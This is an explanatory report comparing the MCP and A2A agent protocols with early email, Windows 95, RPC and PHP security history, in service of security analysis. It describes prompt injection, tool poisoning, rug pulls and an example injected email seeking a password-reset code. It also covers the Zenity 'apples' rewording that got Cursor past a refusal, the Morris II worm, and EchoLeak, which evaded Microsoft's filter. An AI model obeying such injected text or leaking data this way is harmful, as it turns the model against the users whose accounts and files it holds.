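# Historical comparisons between AI agent protocols and earlier unsecured interconnection

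## Agent protocols and how to test a historical comparison

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as a mailbox, a web search or a company database. Agent protocols are shared standards for connecting agents to those tools or to other agents. The two best known are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024 to connect AI applications to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025 so that separate agents could find each other and exchange tasks. Since 2025, security writers have compared both with earlier technologies that people connected before securing them: email, ActiveX and other browser plugins, the npm and PyPI package registries, Internet-of-Things devices, and apps with standing permission to access someone's online accounts. These comparisons imply predictions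 about how soon attackers will come and which defences will work. Judging those predictions requires some knowledge of how the protocols work.

### From language model to agent

A language model takes in text and produces more text. The text it works from at any moment is its context window, which holds the application's standing instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the application has added. The model cannot open a mailbox on its own. If a user asks it to sort out a trip, it lists the steps and the user has to carry them out, becoming the model's hands, as Granados puts it in *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (2026).

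Tools change this with a fairly simple loop. The application puts a list of available tools into the context window, with a description of each. To use one, the model outputs a tool call, which is a block of text in a fixed format that names the tool and the values to pass to it. The application runs the tool, adds the result to the context window as text, and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces an ordinary answer. The model only writes requests, and the application's code carries them out, including any that involve the mailbox.

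An assistant might be able to read its user's email, search the web and open the pages it finds. The user asks it to find the hotel confirmation for Friday and check whether the hotel has parking. The model calls the email tool with a query like "hotel confirmation" and gets back the text of the matching message. It takes the hotel's name from the message, calls the web tool with that name and the word "parking", gets back some page text, and answers. By then the context window holds text from the application's developer, the user, whoever sent the email and whoever wrote the web pages, all in one sequence.

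### One request through MCP

Before MCP, developers wrote a separate connector for each pairing of an AI application with a service. @IT's *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」*, a Japanese explainer, says that n models and m services need n × m connectors, while a common protocol reduces the number towards n + m. For five applications and twenty services, that means a drop from 100 connectors towards 25. MCP's own documentation offers a flattering historical comparison. It likens the protocol to USB-C, as Clubic's *Le MCP, c'est quoi ?* notes.

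The official introduction to the Model Context Protocol (2026) describes three parts. The host is the AI application that the user sees, and it creates an internal MCP client for each connection. Each client connects to an MCP server, a program that offers tools or data and can run on the same machine as the host or on a remote one. For example, the assistant's email tool might come from a server on the user's laptop, and its web tool from a server that a search company runs.

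For the email tool, the client launches the server as a subprocess, a second program running under the first. They exchange messages over standard input and standard output (STDIO), the text channels that programs on one machine use to pass data. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification puts each message on its own line. A local server usually has the same access to files as the user who started it, unless a sandbox (an environment that limits what a program can read, change or contact) confines it. For the web tool, the client sends each message over the internet as an HTTP POST, the kind of request a browser makes when someone submits a form. A remote server can require a credential, and MCP recommends obtaining one through OAuth, a standard way of granting access without handing over a password. The messages mean the same on both routes, according to Model Context Protocol's *Overview*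 (2026) of the transports.

From there the request runs as follows.

1. The client sends each server a `tools/list` request. The email server answers with an entry for each tool: a name such as `search_email`, a description of what the tool does and when to use it, and a schema, which is a formal account of the values the tool accepts.
2. The host merges the entries from all its servers into one catalogue and makes it available to the model. Some hosts load everything at once, others fetch entries as the need arises.
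3. The model picks `search_email` and writes the query. The client passes both to the server in a `tools/call` request.
4. The server searches the mailbox and returns what it found, usually as text. The host puts that text into the context window and the model continues.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers this exchange, lists the tool description in step 1 as a "human-readable" field. But whoever runs the server writes the description, and the model acts on it.

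Accounts from 2025 describe an opening handshake in which client and server exchanged `initialize` messages and could set up a session. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release of 28 July removed both. Each request now carries a version number and a statement of what the client can do, so any copy of a remote server can answer it. This makes large services easier to run but doesn't change how a server's text reaches the model.

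Most of the protection against a bad server comes from outside the protocol. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. It does require clients to treat annotations, the labels a server uses to describe its tools' behaviour, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It largely leaves the host and its user to determine how a client comes to trust a server. A server's list of tools may also change over time, and the protocol has a notification for such changes. A rug pull, meaning a change that makes a tool malicious after the user has approved it, can use this feature.

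### What an attacker can do with text

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. For instance, a stranger could send the hotel guest an email that includes an instruction for the assistant to find the latest password-reset code and open a page on the stranger's website with the code in the address.

If the model complies, the assistant uses its access to the mailbox on behalf of a stranger who has none. A program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it is called a confused deputy. Security writers call it tool poisoning when the same line appears in a tool description, where it can affect the model before the user asks for anything involving the tool. Models cannot reliably separate data from instructions, so a warning in the assistant's standing instructions reduces the danger but does not remove it.

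Neither tool in the example looks alarming alone, because the email server that reads private messages can't send anything out, and the web server that can contact strangers has no private data. A post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog about tool annotations attributes the risk to the session, since users routinely combine tools from several servers. It also reports a proposal by a reader of the programmer Simon Willison's newsletter to label each tool by whether it reads private data, sees untrusted content or can send data out, and never to allow all three capabilities in one session without a check.

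The same post argues that a single injected instruction could cause a leak from any agent with unrestricted access to a computer's command line, however it got that access, and that MCP only makes such a setup easier to assemble. That seems right, and it complicates any historical comparison, because some of the danger comes from the protocol and some from the model, and a precedent may resemble only one of them.

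### Handing work to another agent

A2A standardises how one agent delegates work to another, whereas MCP standardises how an agent uses a tool, according to the summary of the A2A specification in *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026). One agent often needs both. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) describes a hypothetical restaurant manager's agent that negotiates with suppliers' agents over A2A and reads the restaurant's own inventory over MCP.

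In the hotel example, suppose the guest wants to move the booking to Saturday and the hotel has a booking agent. The assistant first fetches that agent's agent card, a structured file at a fixed path on the hotel's website. The card gives the agent's name, its skills, the addresses at which it takes requests and how to authenticate. The assistant then sends a message asking for the change. A message can contain text, files, links or structured data. The booking agent opens a task with an identifier and a state. The state might go from "submitted" to "working", then to "input required" while the booking agent asks whether the guest accepts a higher rate, and finally to "completed". The task's output, here a new confirmation, is called an artifact. The booking agent may answer a quick question with a message instead of opening a task.

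Throughout, the assistant sees only the card, the messages, the task with its states and the artifact. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* makes this a principle called "opaque execution", under which agents cooperate without sharing their plans or how their tools work. Rival companies could hardly use the protocol otherwise. But the guest's side also cannot inspect what produced the hotel agent's reply, even though that reply enters the assistant's context window like any email.

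An agent card raises much the same question as a tool description. Ghumare observes that an agent reads the listed skills when deciding where to send work, and that the examples there are closer to product copy than to documentation. Version 1.0 of A2A introduced signed cards, which let a client verify cryptographically who issued a card, but not whether its description is honest.

### Adoption and scale

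Anthropic released MCP on 25 November 2024. In the version that Willison (2024) described that day in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, the Claude desktop application started the server processes itself. *Two Years of MCP Builders*, by the protocol's lead maintainers (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), dates remote servers and rules for authorization to the specification of 26 March 2025. OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, adopted MCP that same month, and Google said in April that it would too (TechCrunch, cited in Wikipedia's *Model Context Protocol*).

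A2A also launched in April 2025. The Linux Foundation (2025), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced on 23 June that it had taken on A2A. On 9 December, Anthropic donated MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*, 2025). A2A moved into the same fund on 17 August 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack*, 2026). The current MCP specification is dated 2026-07-28. A2A is at version 1.0, its first stable specification, which the project froze on 12 March 2026.

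Soria Parra and Delimarsky count more than 700 million downloads of MCP's software development kits in the thirty days to 23 November 2026, up from more than 90 million in November 2025. Over 4.5 billion of the 5 billion downloads since launch came in the past year. These numbers are a better measure of growth than of use, since automated build systems download the same package repeatedly. Diario TI's *Los servidores MCP ya pueden entregar a Claude instrucciones de uso propias* notes that neither the monthly figure nor Anthropic's count of more than 10,000 connectors for its Claude models has been independently verified. The article also covers a November 2026 feature that lets MCP servers publish agent skills, which are packages of written instructions that an agent loads to do a task. Server operators can now give the model whole procedures as well as tool descriptions, and Diario TI found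 no explanation in Anthropic's announcement of how anyone reviews them.

A2A's use is harder to measure than MCP's, and there is much less public evidence of it. Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports growth from more than 50 supporting organisations to over 150 in a year. But an organisation can support a standard without sending much over it, and neither this number nor the roughly 25,000 GitHub stars that Ghumare reports measures how many tasks agents exchange. Named deployments include Huawei's phone assistant Celia, which uses A2A to hand work to agents inside other apps.

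### Four questions for a precedent

Many successful technologies spread before anyone had secured them, including some whose problems turned out to be bearable. An agent protocol's resemblance to them in this respect alone therefore predicts very little.

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught government officials at Harvard how to use history, proposed a way to test historical analogies in *Thinking in Time* (1986). They advised officials to write down what they know about the present situation, what is unclear and what they are presuming, and then to list the similarities and differences between then and now before relying on an analogy. One of their cases is the swine flu scare of 1976, which began when a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a virus that appeared to be related to the 1918 pandemic strain. Officials with 1918 in mind persuaded President Ford to seek vaccination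 for the whole country. The pandemic never came, and the government halted the programme that December after reports of a paralysing nerve disorder among the more than 40 million Americans vaccinated. A list of differences would have included antibiotics, which doctors in 1976 could use against the bacterial pneumonia that killed many of the victims in 1918.

Writing the list down matters because people choose analogies badly when they do it in their heads. Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992), a study of the American decisions on Vietnam, argues that policymakers tend to pick precedents by surface resemblance and keep them despite contrary evidence.

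For technologies that spread before they were safe, four questions draw out the likenesses and differences that bear on a prediction:

1. What did the technology trust by default? The answer has to name a mechanism, such as a sender's address that nobody checked. "It was insecure" is too vague to compare with anything.
2. How soon did someone abuse that trust, and who was it? Pranksters, advertisers, thieves and governments want different things, and a demonstration by a researcher is weaker evidence than a theft.
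3. Which fix worked, and how long did it take? Many precedents have a trail of fixes that failed first, and these can be as informative as the one that held.
4. What condition made that fix possible? Perhaps one company could update every copy of a program, or a law put the cost on somebody able to act.

The last question is probably the most important. If a fix succeeded because a single company controlled the software, that success gives little reason to expect the same from a protocol with thousands of independent server operators, even if the two cases match closely on the other three questions. The first question already has a partial answer for agents. An MCP host trusts a local server enough to run it, and trusts descriptions and results enough to pass them to the model.

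As of December 2026, MCP is just over two years old and A2A is twenty months old, so only some historical comparisons can be tested yet. If abuse of an earlier technology began within two years, the record of agent protocols so far can already support or contradict the comparison. It is too early to test a precedent in which the fix took a decade, so the lack of a comparable fix for agents today is not evidence for or against the comparison. The choice of precedents is also biased, because security writers remember the technologies that went wrong. Even if every precedent they cite ended in large-scale abuse, that would not establish how often fast-spreading technologies end that way.

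## Who compared agent protocols with the insecure 1990s, and on what grounds

In early April 2025, a little over four months after MCP's release, an article signed Elena Cross appeared on the developer site DEV under the title *The "S" in MCP Stands for Security*. The title reuses an older joke about acronyms that contain no S. Romeo credits the Internet-of-Things version to Tim Kadlec in *How to put the S (for security) into your IoT development*. Cross's article described four ways to attack an agent through MCP, including tool poisoning and the rug pull, and concluded that "we're seeing history repeat itself". It also recommended ScanMCP.com, a scanner for MCP tools.

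Readers on Hacker News soon doubted that Cross existed. In the site's discussion of *The "S" in MCP Stands for Security*, one reader pointed out that the author's account was created that day, that the profile picture looked machine-generated and that a search found no other trace of the author. Another guessed that the article was paid marketing for ScanMCP.com. Neither had proof. Luca Beurer-Kellner, a co-founder of the agent-security company Invariant Labs, added that several of the attacks described in the article came from a note he had published a few days earlier. The remaining example, about unsafe commands, came from Equixly, a security-testing company.

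The article kept circulating despite this. The security company ReversingLabs quoted Cross at length as an "AI DevOps researcher", and by December Tal (2025), in *These Aren't the Tools You're Looking For*, was calling the line about the S his own running joke. Whether the attacks in the article work doesn't depend on who wrote it, and Invariant Labs had released code for testing them. But the article and the pieces that quote it shouldn't count as separate warnings, since most of their evidence comes from the same two companies.

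People have given the same warning about many new technologies, so the reasons behind it matter more than the comparison itself. In June 2016, for example, Hackaday's *IoT Security is an Empty Buzzword* described security professionals trying to prevent a repeat of "1990s PC security fiascos" in connected devices. The Mirai botnet proved them right a few months later.

### What Equixly counted

The most repeated number in the debate comes from Equixly's *MCP Servers* (29 March 2025). Over about a month, the company tested some of the most popular MCP servers and reported that 43% contained command injection flaws, an old and well-understood mistake. For example, a server that shows desktop notifications might add the caller's text to the end of an operating-system command. If that text contains a semicolon followed by a second command, the machine runs both. Equixly also reported that 30%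 of servers would fetch any web address they were given and 22% would read files outside their intended folders, with other problems at 5%.

Equixly doesn't say how many servers it tested, and its four percentages add up to exactly 100. That would be an odd coincidence if they were shares of servers, because one server can have several flaws or none. They may be shares of the flaws found, in which case they don't show how many servers were unsafe. The Cross article raises the figure to "over 43%".

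Later scans don't settle the matter. Securin reports command injection in 70% of the servers it scanned, or 1,770 code repositories. According to ITPro's *MCP servers used by developers and 'vibe coders' are riddled with vulnerabilities*, Backslash Security judged around half of more than 15,000 servers to be dangerously misconfigured or carelessly built. All three companies sell security products or services, and each chose its own sample and its own definition of a flaw. The scans make it likely that insecure servers are common, but they count weaknesses rather than attacks and don't give a rate that could be tracked over time.

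The developers' responses are perhaps more informative. Of those Equixly notified, 30% released fixes, 25% did not answer and 45% called the risk "theoretical" or "acceptable". The last group knew about the flaw and chose to accept it, which is hard to attribute to ignorance.

The comparison with the 1990s implies different forecasts depending on what went wrong then. If the problem was careless coding, flaws should become rarer as developers learn and scanners improve, and patches should work. If the problem was unsafe design, a patched server stays exploitable until someone changes the protocol or the model behind it. If the problem was commercial incentives, known fixes will go unused until insecurity hurts the people who ship the software. All three problems were common in the 1990s, so saying only that agent protocols repeat that decade predicts very little.

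### Careless coding and careless installing

Willison (2025), in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, helped to spread the Cross article but also examined it critically. He classed the command injection example as an implementation error that developers can easily fix. He thought rug pulls could also be prevented if clients showed users the tool descriptions and warned them of changes. He did not see how to fix the danger of mixing tools with untrusted text, which he said is not inherent to MCP.

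Several speakers at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025 compared AI security with that of the 1990s, mainly because of fixable problems. SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025) quotes Nils Amiet of Kudelski Security, who told anyone curious about hacking in the 1990s that "now's your chance". He and his colleague Nathan Hamiel had found flaws in AI coding tools. One in the code reviewer CodeRabbit, since patched, exposed private keys. Amiet blamed much of the problem on developers' lack of security knowledge. Wendy Nather of 1Password, a password-management company, likewise saw newcomers repeating mistakes her generation had already made.

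On the blog *Forgetting the past*, 0x4d44 gives the same explanation, comparing AI engineers to the designers of the Tacoma Narrows bridge, which collapsed in a 40 mph wind in 1940. The designers' generation had come to see lightness as progress and had lost sight of earlier collapses. Similarly, many AI engineers are too young to have lived through an earlier round of security failures. 0x4d44 predicts enthusiastic adoption, followed by a major incident at a well-known company, regulation and finally maturity. But the post also cites the 45% of developers who dismissed the risks, and forgetting does not explain their attitude well.

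In *Old Security Rakes In New MCP Yards*, online by June 2025, Den Delimarsky blames the people who install MCP servers. He argues that an MCP server is either a downloaded program or a web service requesting access to an account. An unknown local program can steal files without prompt injection because it can read them directly. He writes that users are about to step on "the exact same rakes" as in 2001, and that warning boxes won't protect them because people click "Yes". He recommends the same precautions as for any untrusted software, such as known sources, a sandbox and narrow permissions.

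Delimarsky says this is not inherently an MCP problem. He was working on the protocol's authorization rules at the time and later became one of its lead maintainers, so he had a reason to look for the fault elsewhere. Still, he seems right about local programs. Some Hacker News readers made the same point by comparing MCP servers with npm packages and editor extensions. Others replied that the comparison fails for remote servers, which have no direct access to the user's files. However, a remote weather service, for example, may still be able to get the user's agent to send it the user's keys.

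### Unsafe design

Steve Newman bases his comparison on design and develops it in more detail than most. In Second Thoughts' *We're In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security*, written soon after Black Hat 2025, he notes that any program on Windows 95 could do anything to any data on the machine. Windows 95 had to stay compatible with software for MS-DOS, its predecessor from the early 1980s, and developers relied on that freedom, so removing it would have broken thousands of programs. Microsoft and the antivirus companies instead blocked one trick at a time. Early viruses attached themselves to the end of program files, so antivirus tools began looking for files that had grown. The Chernobyl virus then hid its code in unused space inside files.

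According to Newman, Microsoft gave up on fixing Windows 95's security and instead moved its users to a different operating system, Windows NT, a migration that lasted until Windows XP became mainstream in the 2000s. He expects the same cycle of attacks and fixes with agents, which are also useful because they can do almost anything. At Black Hat, researchers had shown 14 attacks on assistants built on Google's Gemini model that hid instructions in things like emails and calendar invitations. Newman knew of no serious attack of this sort outside such tests, but that did not reassure him, because personal computers went on sale in the late 1970s and viruses took another 10 to 15 years to become a serious problem.

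Newman also says where the comparison fails: agents are harder to secure than Windows was. In 1995, secure operating-system design was already a mature science, and the challenge was to move Windows programs and their users onto such a design. (Microsoft had released Windows NT in 1993.) For AI, he writes, nobody knows how to build the secure version "even in principle". He adds in a footnote that the published methods for building safer agents either severely restrict what the agent can be used for or make attacks harder without ruling them out. That leaves no secure design for an agent as general as the ones companies want to sell.

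Newman doesn't discuss a further difference. Microsoft owned Windows and could eventually stop selling the unsafe line, but nobody can withdraw all of MCP's many independent servers.

Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity sells security for AI agents, told the Black Hat audience that "It's the '90s all over again". His evidence also suggests a design problem. SC Media reports that Zenity connected the coding tool Cursor over MCP to Jira, a system for tracking support requests, and asked it to find access keys. When Cursor refused, the researchers asked it to find "apples", defined as any text starting with the characters that usually begin a common type of login token, and it complied. Microsoft had blocked the specific prompts used in another Zenity attack, but Bargury expected reworded prompts to get through. He recommended hard limits that apply however a prompt is worded.

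The mood at the conference was mixed. Grunwald (2025), in *Black Hat*, reports that Mikko Hyppönen reviewed thirty years of malware in his keynote and concluded that software is becoming more secure.

Other writers say the protocol itself is unsafe by design and compare it with remote procedure calls (RPC), a technique that lets a program on one computer run a function on another. Julien Simon, in *Why MCP's Disregard for 40 Years of RPC Best Practices Will Burn Enterprises* (2025), lists what the RPC systems that followed UNIX RPC in 1982 each got right: strict data types, machine-readable contracts, and tracing that follows a request across several services. He finds most of this missing from MCP. His list is more about reliability and cost than security. He treats later additions to MCP, including OAuth support in March 2025, as admissions that Anthropic released it too early, and he blames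 an AI "gold rush" for companies deploying it anyway. His history is a little selective, because CORBA and SOAP, two of the systems he praises, had many of the features he wants, and developers largely abandoned them for simpler interfaces.

A May 2026 post by windshock makes a narrower comparison, with the older RPC systems XML-RPC and Java RMI. The post sets prompt injection aside and focuses on MCP configuration files. Such a file names the command that starts a local server, so anyone who can influence the file can choose what the machine runs. A developer might copy one from a website or receive it with a shared project. Ordinary code scanners can miss the danger because the file contains no faulty code. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* also blames an "architectural design decision" in MCP for letting attackers run commands, and claims that up to 200,000 servers are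 exposed. OX sells security software, but outsiders can check what its claim implies, which is that patching servers one by one won't be enough.

Commentators with similar products don't always agree on whether MCP is insecure by design. Dor Sarig of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that it is, "from a practical standpoint", and compared it to Telnet and early HTTP. Beurer-Kellner, whose company had released its own MCP scanner, said that it is not and that the real issue is that models remain open to prompt injection.

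In *MCP security tracks API's playbook* (June 2026), John P. Mello Jr. compares MCP with web APIs, the interfaces through which programs use online services. He argues that APIs spread with minimal security standards and that API security became a discipline only after a decade of breaches. He says MCP again leaves authentication and sandboxing to whoever deploys a server. Dan Moore of FusionAuth, which sells login software, says in the article that "left to the implementer" has historically meant skipped until a breach. Mello somewhat overstates the gap in authentication, since by then MCP had included OAuth rules for remote servers for over a year, though servers did not have to use them.

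Mello notes two differences between MCP and ordinary APIs. A developer writes the program that calls an ordinary API, so its behaviour is predictable, while a model chooses its own calls and may change them according to what it has just read. Security guidance, however, has come much sooner for MCP. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security advice, had no top-ten list of API risks until 2019, but it has already published two guides for MCP. The article appeared on the blog of ReversingLabs, which sells software supply-chain security, and the experts it quotes work for vendors. One of them, a ReversingLabs director, recommends checking software components and keeping an inventory of them, which is close to what his employer sells but is also ordinary good practice.

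### Commercial incentives

Martens (2026) argues in *We've Been Here Before and We Knew It Was Coming* that nobody forgot the 1990s. The security chiefs at Black Hat laughed at the jokes because they recognised the problem. He says companies deploy unsafe agents anyway because the gains from shipping early are immediate and go to the company, while the costs of a breach are spread across customers, shareholders and other firms. He writes, "No executive ever got a bonus for the breach that didn't happen". These incentives explain Equixly's 45% better than youth or ignorance does. If he is right, training and published guidance will achieve little by themselves.

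Martens's account of what changes the incentives is weaker. He credits the ILOVEYOU, Code Red and SQL Slammer worms with making security worth paying for, after which the industry moved from guarding the edge of its networks to watching what happened inside them. He works for Upwind, which sells that kind of monitoring. If the problem is that someone else bears the cost of a breach, legal liability or pressure from customers would seem to address it more directly than a monitoring product. Some of the "expensive, visible failures" he lists for AI involve attackers using AI as a weapon, so they are weak evidence about whether companies' own agents are safe.

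Privacy International, a campaign group with its own aims but no security product to sell, makes a similar complaint. Its *Risks in turning AI chatbots into AI agents... and using MCP* finds that the industry has no real answer to prompt injection and "continues to rush ahead with deployment".

In *The Agent Stack Has a 1998 Problem*, Crosley (2026) bases the comparison on both careless coding and incentives, and dates it to June 1998. That month PHP 3, a language for building websites, came out with a setting called register_globals switched on. The setting turned values from a visitor's request into variables inside the program, so a visitor who added "admin=1" to a web address might become an administrator on a badly written site. PHP's developers changed the default almost four years later, in April 2002. For agents, Crosley points to two medium-severity flaws published on 29 June 2026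 in Cherry Studio, a desktop agent application. One was in the code that completes an OAuth login for MCP. MCP's security guidance had covered OAuth attacks at length a year earlier, but that knowledge had not reached the people writing the integration.

Crosley makes a testable forecast that agents will have their equivalent of Code Red, which infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours in July 2001, before they acquire a security culture. He thinks it would most likely be a prompt injection that copies itself from agent to agent through shared MCP servers, or a mass theft of credentials through one popular integration. He expects safe defaults to follow. His history supports the prediction about defaults less firmly than the prediction of an attack, because Code Red and Slammer, as he acknowledges, exploited Microsoft server software and had nothing to do with PHP, and he offers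 no evidence that the worms caused PHP's developers to change their default.

### How quickly MCP is adding protection

Samuel Colvin disputes the idea that MCP's developers are slow to learn. He runs Pydantic, a widely used Python library, and helps maintain MCP's Python components as a volunteer. In Olvera (2025), *The risks in the protocol connecting AI to the digital world*, he concedes that "We could have been more deliberate about designing an authentication system" and that many servers were late to implement the one MCP was adding. But he says critics were treating a delay of weeks or months as an enormous issue when "it's moving unbelievably fast compared to most protocols".

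The dates mostly support Colvin. MCP had authorization rules four months after its release, while PHP took nearly four years to change one default. One of Equixly's design complaints was that MCP put session identifiers in web addresses, where logs could expose them. That no longer applies, because the current specification has no protocol sessions. Colvin is a maintainer of the protocol and has an interest in its reputation, but anyone can check the revisions.

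Publishing a rule, however, is faster than getting people to follow it. When the July 2026 revision came out, the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts MCP, wrote that most enterprises were still running the November 2025 version. It also described developers connecting a dozen servers to their coding agents before company infrastructure teams could ask any questions.

Authentication also addresses only part of what the critics describe. It can establish which user or program is making a request, but Jason Keirstead of the security company Simbian told Olvera that even this becomes hard to trace when 100,000 employees' agents choose for themselves which systems to contact. An email server with perfect authentication would still pass the assistant a stranger's message, including any instructions in it.

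## Early email and spam

Email is the oldest of the precedents and probably the closest to A2A, because both let strangers send messages to anyone whose address they know. It also has the longest record of people adding authentication to a protocol that had none, and of spammers adapting.

### Why anyone could write under any name

Mail servers pass messages to each other with the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), which took its lasting form in August 1982. *RFC 5321* (Klensin, 2008), a later revision of the standard, gives a sample session. A server at bar.com connects to one at foo.com, gives Smith as the sender, and names the recipients one by one. The foo.com server accepts Jones and Brown but rejects Green, who has no mailbox there. The bar.com server then sends the text. The foo.com server has checked whether each recipient is one of its users, but not whether the mail came from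 Smith.

A message also names its sender in two places. The envelope address, given during the session, tells servers where to return undeliverable mail. The "From" line that the reader sees is in the headers inside the message (Princeton University, 2025). SMTP doesn't require the two to match or either to be true. According to Privacy Guides' *Email Security* (2025), a mail program will by default "just blindly accept" the name it receives.

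This was tolerable on a research network whose operators mostly knew each other. Even there, the marketer Gary Thuerk had sent an advertisement for computers to about 400 people in 1978, four years before the SMTP standard. But bulk spam became a serious problem only in the mid-1990s, after the public came online and more than ten years after the standard.

When sender authentication was still a proposal, it was already too late to replace SMTP, the protocol used to send email. ACM Queue pointed out at the time that breaking hundreds of millions of mail programs and servers would be disastrous. Some servers had still not adopted a major 1993 extension more than a decade later. TrustedSec's *Real or Fake?* notes that a modern server will still accept mail sent with the original 1981 version of SMTP. The defences against spam are therefore additions to the protocol, and they work only if receiving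 servers choose to apply them.

### From blocklists to sender rules

Blocklists were the first defense against spam. In 1997 Paul Vixie built a list of internet addresses known to send spam, which any mail server could check before accepting a connection. Spammers responded by sending from botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, and the blocklists grew as a result. In spring 2008 one blocklist held between 4 and 6 million addresses at any time.

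Content filters look at a message's text. In 2002, Paul Graham popularised a statistical version that learns how often each word occurs in spam and in wanted mail, then combines these frequencies into the probability that a new message is spam. He reasoned that spammers can disguise where a message comes from but still have to include the sales pitch.

Neither method establishes who sent a message. Three later checks address that, and a forged message that appears to come from bank.example illustrates how they work.

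- Sender Policy Framework (SPF), published as a specification in 2006, lets the bank list the servers allowed to send its mail. The receiving server compares the connecting machine with that list, but it looks up the domain in the envelope address. A spammer can put a domain of their own there, pass the check and still write bank.example in the "From" line. qua3k, in *Email (In)security*, calls SPF alone "almost useless" against spoofing for this reason.
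- DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), from 2007, adds a cryptographic signature. It proves that a particular domain signed the message and that nobody has since changed the signed parts. The signing domain need not be the one in the "From" line, so the spammer can sign with their own.
- DMARC, which a group of companies published in 2012, closes that gap. A message passes only if SPF or DKIM succeeds for a domain that matches the "From" line. The bank can also ask receivers to quarantine or reject messages that fail, although, as Suped's *RFC 9989 explained* points out, the receiver makes the final decision.

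A DMARC pass means that the domain in the "From" line authorised the message. The IETF's draft standard, *DMARCbis* (2024), states that DMARC does not cover lookalike domains or misleading display names. A criminal who registers bank-example.com can therefore send mail from it that passes DMARC. Mail can also pass when it comes from a real employee's compromised account or from a legitimate company sending unsolicited messages. Vixie had defined spam by the recipient's lack of consent, which authentication does not check.

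Adoption was slow until the largest mailbox providers forced it. In February 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to use all three checks, keep spam complaints low and let people unsubscribe from marketing mail with one click. Google counted anyone sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts as a bulk sender. DMARC reached the standards track of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) only on 20 May 2026, according to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026), almost 44 years after SMTP.

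Receivers also still use the older methods. *Email was into agents before they were cool* (Farley, 2026) describes a typical sequence in which the server consults blocklists, checks SPF and DMARC, and then scans the message for spam, malware and suspicious links. By industry estimates, spam fell from about 89% of email in 2010 to 47% in 2024. No single check produced this decline.

### The economics of sending

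A spammer makes money when

response rate × profit per response > cost per message.

In 2008 a group of computer scientists measured the revenue per spam message by infiltrating Storm, a large botnet. They changed the links in some of its pharmacy spam to lead to a copy of the shop that they controlled. Over 26 days the botnet sent about 350 million of these messages. The researchers counted a visit to the purchase page as a sale, and 28 visitors reached it, or one per 12.5 million messages. At an average price of nearly $100, the sales would have brought in $2,731.88, or about $7.80 per million messages.

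Hiring someone to send spam cost a little under $80 per million emails at the time, so a spammer who paid that price would have lost about nine-tenths of the money. Storm kept sending anyway, and the researchers suspected that its operators were advertising for themselves, which would make the labour of writing and running the botnet their main cost. The researchers warned against applying their rates to other campaigns.

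Margins this thin help explain why imperfect filters were useful. A filter that stops nine in ten messages cuts the response rate tenfold without lowering the sender's costs, which can make a campaign unprofitable even though plenty of spam still arrives.

When the recipient is an agent that can act, the profit per response depends on what the agent can access, such as a password-reset code or a company's files, rather than on what a person can be persuaded to buy. The response rate changes even more, because spam had to persuade a person to open the message, believe it and pay, while a message to an agent can trigger an action directly if the model takes the text as an instruction. The agent's owner may never see the message.

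People also differ in what they fall for, whereas copies of the same assistant respond in much the same way. An attacker can buy a subscription, try messages until one works, and then send that one to everybody else who uses the product. But a single change by the vendor can also bring the response rate close to zero for all users at once, while no spam filter update ever came close to eliminating human gullibility.

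Suppose a language model writes a tailored message for one cent and a successful theft is worth $100. The attacker breaks even at one success in 10,000 messages. Storm's pharmacy spam had a success rate 1,250 times lower than that, but an attack on a vulnerable agent could plausibly exceed the break-even rate. Mass-produced text at Storm-era prices would need only one success in 1.25 million messages to break even on the same $100 theft.

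Reading a message also costs the recipient money. A person can delete spam after a glance at the subject line, while an agent may run the whole message through a model. If a message contains 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and the model costs $1 per million tokens, reading it costs a tenth of a cent, about 12 times what a spammer in 2008 paid to send one. A sender could therefore run up a recipient's bill without getting a response. The obvious defence is to run cheap checks first, as mail servers already do, before passing a message to the expensive model.

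### Two attacks on email assistants

Researchers have shown that a malicious email can make an AI assistant leak private data and spread the attack to other assistants. In March 2024 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi presented Morris II, a worm named after the Morris worm of 1988. They built an email assistant that stored incoming messages and retrieved relevant ones when drafting replies. A prompt in their malicious email made the model copy that prompt into its reply, along with private data from the user's other mail. The recipient's assistant then stored the reply and could spread the prompt in the same way.

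The worm worked with several of the leading models of the time, but only in an assistant that the researchers had built and on machines they controlled. It also relied on the assistant sending replies automatically. In a product that shows users each draft before sending it, a user would have to approve every step of the infection.

EchoLeak, a vulnerability that Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, which businesses were already using. An attacker could send an ordinary-looking email containing hidden instructions. When the recipient later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot would retrieve the email along with internal documents. The instructions would make Copilot put confidential text in the address of an image, and the recipient's software would leak the text by trying to load the image. The recipient didn't have to click on anything or even open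 the email.

The researchers evaded Microsoft's filter for injected instructions by wording theirs as if they were meant for the human reader. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no affected customers. EchoLeak is stronger evidence than Morris II because it worked against a real product, but both were demonstrations. SPF, DKIM and DMARC would not have stopped it, since the attacker could have sent the email from their own authenticated domain.

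### Email as a model for agents

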